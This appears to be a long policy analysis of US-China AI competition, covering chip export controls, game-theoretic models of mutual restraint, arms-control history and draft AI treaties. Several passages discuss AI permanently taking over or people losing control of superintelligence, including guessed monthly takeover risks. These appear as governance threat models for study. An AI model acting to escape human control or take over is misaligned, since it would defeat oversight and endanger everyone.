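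Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres, without bringing hardware into China. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict this. Its rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. This equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer chips.

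Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a large customer among several sites. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit. Operators that already do so have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. A licence is needed even if someone else uses the computing power to train models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

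Washington now requires a licence before a Chinese company can rent the equivalent of 750 H200s abroad, although its earlier H200 approvals allowed the sale of more than 825,000 similar chips.

### The Treasury, the Commerce Department and Beijing's conditions

The inconsistency partly reflects a dispute inside the Trump administration. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. In November Bessent criticised the "leakage" of chips to China and blamed the Commerce Department for slow action against suspected Chinese fronts such as Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Commerce "has the pen", he said, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Within days the department issued the rule on rented computing, which its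 announcement said was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that unusual wording as a sign of the split.

Trump has accepted parts of both positions. He said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell none, but that China would then make its own.

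Domestic politics may also have decided the timing. Voice of America's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the scandal over Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. If Doshi is right, Washington tightened its controls for reasons unrelated to how China develops AI, so Beijing would have little reason to expect restraint in AI to loosen them.

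China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" that ran counter to the two countries' common understandings, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Beijing objects to the chip controls in general, but it does not appear to have publicly demanded that Washington lift them before it will discuss limits on AI. Its known terms, reported in Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), were equal rules for American companies and an agreed line between security threats and mere competition. Xi then agreed to the AI dialogue in September with the controls still in force.

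Drawing that line could still bring the controls into the talks, since Washington justifies them on security grounds. Amodei ran into the same problem in his September essay, where he called for keeping the controls on the most advanced chips but also said that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation. A Chinese state newspaper dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). Amodei's position is coherent, because a secure lead makes slowing down less risky for America. But if Washington plans to keep its controls whatever China does, it cannot also offer to relax them as a reward for restraint.

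### Three ways trade could change the payoffs

In the RAND example where the gain from racing alone is G = 1.2 and the shared cost is c = 1, a country's payoff is 7.2 if it races alone and 7 if it joins in restraint. Trade has to make up that difference of 0.2.

**Sharing the benefits of AGI** raises the payoff for coming second. Suppose the winner must give the loser an amount t. Mutual restraint is still worth 7, because each side is equally likely to pay or to receive. Racing alone is now worth

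7.2 − 0.4t,

because the country that races usually wins and therefore usually pays. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once t exceeds 0.5, or 5% of the first prize of 10. If t is 1, a country should hold back when it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. If t is 2, the figure is 40%.

A small transfer therefore has a large effect in the model, but the promise has to bind a country that has just broken an agreement and won the race. If the winner gains overwhelming power, nobody can force it to share the benefits. A promise to share is more believable if AGI brings large commercial gains without military dominance, or if each country already holds assets that the other can't take back, such as shares in the other's companies or copies of the other's models.

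**Continuing trade before AGI arrives** rewards restraint year by year. In the repeated version of the game, trade has to make a round of mutual restraint worth more to each country than a round in which it races and the other doesn't. How much more depends on p, the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round.

| p | Average rounds of trade before AGI | Extra benefit needed per round |
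|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The expected total benefit from trade is always 0.2, the advantage of racing alone. When AGI is far off, trade can supply that total in small amounts over many rounds. When p falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the expected number of rounds falls from four to a quarter, so the benefit per round has to rise sixteenfold, from 0.05 to 0.8. That is an increase from less than 1% of the payoff from restraint to more than 11%.

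The present trade terms add no incentive to choose restraint over racing, however large their benefits, because neither country's benefits depend on that choice. China gets lower tariffs on toys whether or not it races to AGI, and the United States gets rare earths whether or not its laboratories slow down.

**Threatening to cut off trade** puts a penalty F on a country that races while its rival holds back. If punishment is certain, any penalty above 0.2 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. If the rival has only a 50% chance of discovering the breach in time, the penalty has to exceed 0.4. The penalty also lowers how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same, from an impossible 120% to G/(c + F), which is 60% if F is 1. But the penalty doesn't remove the danger of a mutual race. A country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing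 too, since neither could then punish the other for breaking an agreement.

A threat is more believable if it costs little to carry out. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule on rented computing might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said total revenue would not suffer because demand for its newest chips was so strong, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, Washington can withhold chips at little cost to the industry. China loses export income when it withholds minerals, but its controls in 2025 hurt American manufacturers enough to bring a quick deal.

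### Technology in return for restraint

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) asked whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race.

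The model has two countries, a leader and a laggard. In each period, both decide whether to do research, which may bring a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both countries. Eventually one discovery produces "transformative AI", which brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of technology, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader withholds technology or the laggard resumes research, the bargain ends and the race restarts. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets tested technology without paying to develop it, and both face fewer accidents.

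The bargain depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of the draft's examples, it works if the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. Higher stakes can also help the bargain work. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader has less to fear from a race and won't share at any gap.

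Offering cash for restraint often works less well than sharing technology. If the leader keeps paying the laggard to stop research, each discovery the leader makes widens the gap. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it leaves the deal while it still has a chance of winning. The leader foresees that too, and the deal collapses. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology avoids both problems because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

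Stafford and Trager also found cases in which the bargain holds even if one side goes unmonitored. If AGI is far off or accidents are costly, a laggard may gain too little from secret research to risk losing the shared technology.

The nuclear precedent partly supports trading technology for restraint. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, though American and Soviet protection of allies also explains some of that restraint. Stafford and Trager acknowledge evidence that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek a bomb, and a similar effect is the main danger of applying the idea to AI. A reactor can at least be distinguished from a warhead, but with a general-purpose AI model, the civilian technology that the leader hands over may be most of what the laggard needs to catch up.

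The bargain also would not slow the leader. It replaces a race between two countries with a steady advance by one, and China would have to accept that the United States will reach AGI first. That seems unlikely for a country only two to ten months behind, whose government has refused even to let in most of the H200s. Nor does a gap given in months show whether the two countries are in the middle range where the bargain works, because the model measures the gap in discoveries.

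Neither government appears to have proposed such an exchange. When OpenAI's leaders suggested an IAEA for superintelligence in 2023, they were thinking more of the agency's inspections than of its technical help. China now proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization and gives away its models' weights, but it doesn't ask anyone to stop research in return. The American sales of H200 chips also came with no condition about AGI.

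### Selling chips to a rival

Selling chips to China could help it build more capable AI. Buyers keep chips for years, so Washington can't take back the reward if China breaks its promise. A large sale therefore resembles the single payment that fails in Stafford and Trager's model. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, advised Trump before the September summit not to trade his leverage on technology for short-term stability.

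Rented computing suits a bargain better because an operator in Malaysia can shut out a Chinese customer within hours, and the United States could renew the licence each month for as long as China kept its side of the agreement. The new rule gives Washington the legal means to do this, since it requires licences for rentals rather than banning them, but officials have so far presented it only as a way to close a loophole. China would still get useful work from rented chips until Washington cut off access.

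The models also differ on how much harm this would do. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller American lead makes a joint pause easier to sustain. In others, close rivals take less care over safety because each has a real chance of winning. Chip sales might therefore make an agreement more attractive but its collapse more dangerous.

### China's own chips

Critics of export controls say that they push China to make its own chips, which leaves Washington with nothing to offer. Before the controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market. By May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share of China's AI accelerator market at effectively zero. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek increasingly advertise that they use Huawei's chips.

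Beijing kept pursuing self-sufficiency in chips even after Washington offered the H200. Lutnick told a Senate hearing that the Chinese government was trying to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry". Selling chips therefore may not stop that effort any more than withholding them does. Washington has reversed its policy several times, so Beijing has good reason not to rely on American supplies. It would probably want a long-term guarantee before agreeing to restraint in exchange for chips, but no president can bind the next one without a treaty.

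The offer also loses value as Chinese chips improve. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chipmaking. If so, access to American computing will be worth something for most of this decade. But the table of repeated rounds suggests its value has to rise as AGI approaches, and progress at Huawei would lower it.

### Smuggling

A threat to cut off chips is weaker if China can get them anyway. Suppose losing legal supply would lower a country's payoff in the RAND model by 0.3, more than the 0.2 it gains by racing alone. If smugglers replace 40% of the lost chips, the penalty falls to 0.18 and racing becomes worthwhile again. Smuggling also makes legal chips a weaker reward, because they are worth less to a company that already has illegal ones.

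Smuggling also makes compliance harder to judge. If American chips turn up in an undeclared Chinese data centre, Washington may suspect that the government is hiding a project, when in fact a private company bought them from a smuggler. The November rule is meant to restrict such routes by requiring suppliers to find out who owns a foreign data centre's customers. Tracking individual chips would provide stronger evidence, but that is more a matter of verification than of trade.

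### Linking AI to other disputes

Once an AI agreement depends on trade, an unrelated dispute can end it. If an agreement is linked to five other disputes, and each independently has a 10% chance of ending it in a given year, it has a 59% chance of lasting the year.

Disputes between the two countries already spread in this way. In August 2026 China answered American measures on forced labour, chips and telecommunications by tightening controls on drone parts and investigating imported printers (Global Times, *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures*, 2026). Beijing also threatened countermeasures over the rule on rented computing, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the chip dispute might affect the AI safety talks. The meeting produced no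 new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026).

The Korea Times opinion article *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) concludes that the two governments should keep AI safety separate from their economic contest and avoid any package deal. It argues, "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." This is sound advice for incident warnings and safety testing, because both countries benefit from them without being offered anything in return. But if G exceeds c, neither country will keep to a limit on development unless something else makes up the difference, and trade is one of the few things either can offer.

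The governments could reduce the risk by linking licensed computing only to specific limits on AI, and leaving out soybeans, aircraft and shipping fees. They would need to agree in advance what counts as a breach, so that neither could use a tariff dispute as an excuse to stop supplies. Bessent is unusually well placed to make such an offer, because he leads for the United States on both trade and AI and directed the November rule. So far, though, his department has used the rule only to deny China computing power.

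## What earlier arms control between rivals shows

A bargain that rewards a country for restraint works only if the other side can see that it is holding back. Governments have faced this problem before with warships, missiles and biological weapons. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies, so limits that rivals accepted freely are rarer.

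### Why rivals seldom agree to limits

Two rivals could both save money by keeping the same military balance with fewer weapons, but they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because of a transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating also see secrets that would help an attacker, so governments refuse to give them that much access. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a government could prove its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere.

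In their model, one country might secretly build a weapon while another watches it. Leaving out the discount for delay, cheating does not pay if

(λ + (1 − λ)τ)S ≥ λD − k,

where

- S is what the two countries together save by having a deal, and so the most that a cheat can lose
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon
- τ is the chance that the other side detects secret work that has not yet succeeded
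- D is what the weapon would gain its owner
- k is the cost of the work.

Suppose S is 10, λ is 0.1 and k is 1. If D is 50, a 33% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, so satellites with a 40% chance of detecting it are enough. If D is 80, the chance has to be at least 67%, and the watched country must let inspectors in. But inspections that thorough may reveal so much that the inspecting country would gain by breaking the deal and attacking. If so, the two countries won't reach a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, some level of inspection would always support an agreement, however tempting the weapon was.

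The RAND model of the AI race gives a similar result. With G at 1.2 and c at 2, a country holds back if it is at least 60% sure that its rival will too. Inspections that raise its confidence from 50% to 80% would therefore lead it to hold back. But if the inspections also reveal secrets worth an extra 0.5 to a country that races, the threshold rises to 85% and it still races.

Coe and Vaynman looked for the trade-off in three settings: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To verify the suspension, the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also guarded Saddam. At the time, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated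 earlier inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

The three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that arming the trade-off caused. The documents show that officials worried about the trade-off. In the early 1930s, for example, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

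### When civilian and military uses look alike

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Some technologies changed category over time, which gave 29 cases. Inspectors have to look closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look exposes many other secrets.

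| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: agreements reached | Warships, aircraft, artillery: many agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953: one agreement, on biological weapons |

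Anti-satellite weapons show how negotiations can fail when a weapon is hard to tell apart from peaceful technology and inspections would expose military secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit these weapons three times between 1978 and 1989. Moscow wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Washington could not find an acceptable way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting satellites would disclose too much about American forces.

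The groups are small, with two cases in the easiest and five in the hardest, and Vaynman and Volpe did their own grading of the technologies. They place AI in the hardest group. An AI system's military purpose may be visible only in its inner workings, and a state that exposed those would also expose many other weapons and products.

### Battleships and the Washington Naval Treaty

On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their largest warships. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) capped the total tonnage of replacement battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No such ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had a separate, smaller allowance.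 The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could check compliance through spies and newspaper reports. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Air forces were hard to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers.

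Under the Washington Naval Treaty, navies scrapped many battleships and saved a great deal of money, but they kept competing in other types of ship. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, explain that most battleship allowances were already full while the carrier allowances were nearly empty, which encouraged navies to turn unfinished hulls into carriers. Navies also built many more cruisers, destroyers and submarines until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those as well.

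Japan had accepted 60% of the American tonnage partly because, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes, the treaty also limited the American fleet. Even so, many Japanese resented the ratio. In 1934, after invading Manchuria, Japan gave notice that it would not renew the limits. Few Americans were alarmed when talks on new limits failed. The Los Angeles Times wrote, "So now for a naval race!", according to the U.S. Naval Institute, which also cites the historian Stephen Pelz's view that this race culminated at Pearl Harbor.

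Costlow (2022) concludes in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that the 1922 naval treaty only confirmed what governments had already decided. Britain, for example, had told its armed forces in 1919 to budget on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years. This is a persuasive explanation of the treaty's timing, and it is discouraging for AI because the US government has made no such decision. But it doesn't explain why the three largest naval powers wanted a treaty, which was that each could safely build less only if the others did too.

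### Missile defences and missile launchers

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. An effective missile defense might tempt a country to strike first, and would push its rival to build more missiles to get through. The second agreement, SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years.

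Each country checked the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. A joint commission handled complaints. A similar freeze had failed in 1964 because the United States demanded inspections and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to military missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. By about 1970 the Soviet Union was putting its military missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets still stood on launch pads above ground. Both explanations can be true, since monitoring by satellite required satellites that could see silos and missiles that were kept in them.

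Satellites could show launchers but not the warheads inside the missiles. Both countries therefore fitted several warheads to each missile, and warhead numbers climbed while launcher numbers stayed within the limits. The main breach of the ABM Treaty was easier to see. In 1983 American intelligence spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited.

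*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims governments pursue in arms control talks: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. It finds all three in the Nixon administration's handling of the ABM Treaty. Rivals can therefore sign the same limits for different reasons, and American officials who want to stay ahead of China could negotiate without giving up that aim.

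### The INF Treaty and its inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went further by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The missiles were small and travelled on trucks, often at night, so satellites could not count them reliably.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that worked on stealth aircraft and radar. The negotiators then narrowed the inspections until both sides could accept them. Each country allowed permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile factory. The Soviet plant made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked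 like that of the banned SS-20. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that could tell the two apart by measuring the second stage through the closed canister, while revealing little else.

Soviet politics had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev's circle concluded that the military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, whose exposure would embarrass the generals but not weaken the country. Vaynman argues more generally that political upheaval can make a closely monitored agreement possible. A government certain that its enemy will cheat has no reason to negotiate, but one that has become unsure may risk an agreement if it can monitor the other side closely. By that reasoning, Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 is weak evidence of what a later president, or a frightened one, might accept.

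The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, and inspections ended ten years later, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, partly because China had never joined and was free to deploy missiles of the same range. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty among several abandoned agreements that had made East-West competition more predictable. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of another, the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

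The INF inspections worked while they lasted. After they ended, US intelligence still detected the suspected breach, but this gave Washington no way to make Russia comply.

### A ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It permits the same organisms for vaccines, medicine and defensive research, so whether a laboratory is legal depends on what its owners intend. The convention has no inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

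The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many for Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

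The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so it probably thought it had little to lose from a weak treaty. Later attempts to add inspections faced a trade-off between transparency and security. In 2001 the US government rejected a draft inspection system, partly to protect its biodefence laboratories and its companies' trade secrets.

Of the four cases, this is the closest to AI. Like Biopreparat, a covert AI project could employ civilian scientists in ordinary-looking buildings on work that resembles legitimate research. But a large AI project needs far more electricity than a germ laboratory, and it needs chips that only a few companies can make.

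### China's record

China played no part in the SALT or INF agreements, but it accepts some limits. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and it allows international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1997 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian states to limit troops and heavy weapons within 100 kilometres of their shared borders and to allow inspections. China and the Soviet Union had fought along part of that border in 1969.

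China has accepted much less on nuclear weapons. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it is not in force. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that American officials say China secretly conducted a test explosion in 2020, and that Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". China denies the accusation, and the United States has not published enough evidence to settle the matter.

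In 2020 China, which had a few hundred nuclear warheads, refused to join three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, which had several thousand each. A Chinese official said his country would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. China held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 but suspended them in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Trump now wants a "new era of arms control" that includes China.

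Vaynman and Volpe think China is unwilling to consider nuclear limits until it catches up. If Beijing applies the same reasoning to AI, its willingness to accept an agreement would depend on what the agreement capped. China is only months behind the United States in the quality of its models but much further behind in advanced chips. A freeze on computing power at present levels would hold China in an inferior position, as the 1922 naval treaty did Japan, and Chinese leaders could expect the same resentment at home.

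### Which parts of AI are countable

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the comparison with weapons because treaties such as SALT worked by counting objects and capping their number, whereas AI is a general capability. The same model can write a legal brief and plan an email fraud, with no change that an inspector could see. Countries compete through computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and they argue that none of these is suited to inspection or caps. Dodge and Hochberg say the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument. They also expect China to cheat while American law makes American companies comply. They would have the United States deny China chips and chipmaking tools instead, and they think the resulting advantage could last five to ten years.

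The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, said in August that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The history partly supports this. The United States stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention after the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, and it waited five years to leave the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it. But it also complained about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which breached the ABM Treaty, until Moscow agreed to dismantle it.

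Katzke and Futerman had already accepted in 2024 that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, for the reasons that Vaynman and Volpe give. But they think a project to build superintelligence would look different from civilian work, because it would need the largest data centres, full of recognisable AI chips. Neither the economy nor the armed forces would depend on the project's product until it succeeded. A government could protect its other secrets by keeping the project's computers apart from those that run military AI.

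This answers part of the objection. Nobody can count a model's possible uses, as Dodge and Hochberg say, but they assume in their own policy that officials can track chips. The American rule on rented computing already sets a numerical limit. But an American company may train its next commercial model in the same kind of data centre that a superintelligence project would use, so an outsider would see a project's size more easily than its purpose. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that even size would become a poor guide if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

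Judged against the earlier cases, the parts of AI differ widely:

| Part of AI | Can a rival count it? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Factories for the most advanced chips | Yes, since they are few, large and slow to build | Shipyards for battleships |
| Large data centres | The buildings, yes; the work inside, only with access | Nuclear plants, which outsiders can locate but not check without inspectors |
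| AI chips | Fairly well at the factory, less well after sale | Truck-mounted missiles |
| Computing power used in one training run | The operator can; a rival needs access or trustworthy records | Warheads inside a missile |
| Model weights | No, since anyone who has them can copy them | Germ cultures |
| Methods and skill | No | The expertise that Iraq's weapons scientists kept |

An agreement that counts hardware would limit capability only indirectly, and less effectively over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a developer who stayed within a fixed cap could, after three years, build a model that would originally have needed eight times the cap. Kimi K3's strong results on limited resources suggest that the problem is real. Governments would have to lower the cap regularly, which the naval powers and the SALT negotiators found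 much harder than setting one.

Where counting fails, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour, because a rival can observe an attack without inspecting the system that carried it out. The understandings on human control of weapons partly govern behaviour, although a rival could not easily see whether a person had made the decision. Under such rules, however, a government learns of a breach only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a company, but a rule against losing control of a superintelligence would be of very little use if the loss of control were the first proof of a violation.

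## What an AI treaty would limit and how it would answer a breach

Proposed AI treaties would stop dangerous uses, large training runs, rapid progress or whole lines of research before people lose control of an AI. So far, research groups and companies have made these proposals. Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have proposed a limit on how capable an AI may become.

### Four kinds of limit

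| Limit | What it forbids | Whom it binds | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on particular uses | Acts such as AI cyberattacks on power grids | Mainly armed forces and intelligence agencies | Building and selling any model |
| Cap on training compute | Training runs above a set number of operations | Developers with enough chips to reach the cap | Smaller training runs; use of existing models |
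| Slower capability growth | Spending more than a set share of computing power on better models | The few leading developers | Sales to customers, safety research and slower progress |
| Halt to superintelligence | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Everyone, including countries outside the agreement | Existing models and specialised AI, for example in medicine |

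A ban on certain uses of AI is the easiest to agree on, because neither country has to give up any model it has built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a worldwide halt, would start with a joint American and Chinese promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, according to the *Summary* of its draft treaty. Such promises do little to slow a race, since they don't reduce the reward for developing AGI first. A Chinese proposal quoted by the Center for American Progress goes slightly further, calling for "joint testing and possible regulation" of "capabilities that could genuinely cause serious harm".

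AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes several ways to slow capability growth without stopping it. One would require leading companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for building better models. They would also have to publish the safety research. A company that passed off capability work as safety work would therefore give the results to its competitors, so auditors would not need to tell the two apart. Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. This would slow progress most when AI was speeding up its own development, which is when extra time would be most valuable.

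The group's preferred option is a government limit on risk itself, enforced by outside assessors who would estimate the danger from each company. Its example limit is a 1% chance per company per month of AI permanently taking over. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42%. The group compares this with a 75% risk at full speed. These numbers are guesses, and no aviation regulator would accept risks this high.

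Any rule of this kind must define capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict borderline activities and ignore those that need little computing power. They think it is worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to restrict work that doesn't.

A halt is much harder to sustain than a slowdown because each country gives up more. In the RAND example, two countries that both hold back get 7 each, because each still has an even chance of winning the first prize later. Under a halt, neither wins it. Suppose that ordinary AI is worth 4 to each country, the same as coming second. A country that broke the halt alone would expect 8.2 − c, where c is the harm that racing does to both. Without a penalty, the halt therefore holds only if c is above 4.2, while a slowdown needs c to be above only 1.2. A government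 that put c at 2 would keep to a slowdown if it trusted its rival, but it would break a halt unless it expected a penalty above 2.2.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for a halt. Its fifteen articles would stay in force until researchers know how to keep superintelligence under control, which might take decades.

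Article I forbids countries from developing superintelligence or letting anyone under their jurisdiction do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that ability, so Article II presumes that anyone who, without permission, exceeds the draft's limits on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training is trying to build superintelligence.

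| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developer reports its code and data first; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The separate limit for older models deals with weights that companies have already published. Nobody can recall those weights, but a treaty can forbid the heavy retraining that would make the models much more capable. The main cap is deliberately set below the state of the art. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each, and training DeepSeek-V3 had taken 3 × 10²⁴.

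Article IV gives each leading power a say over the other's companies. An American firm that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at its data centre. It could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft allows exceptions for work such as medical AI, self-driving cars and safety tests.

Article V covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to bring all such clusters into declared facilities open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could use their chips remotely after moving them. The threshold in the American rule of November 2026 on rented computing is about 47 times as high, so the draft would affect many universities and small firms that the rule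 does not cover. Article VI would require any factory that inspectors can't monitor to stop making AI chips.

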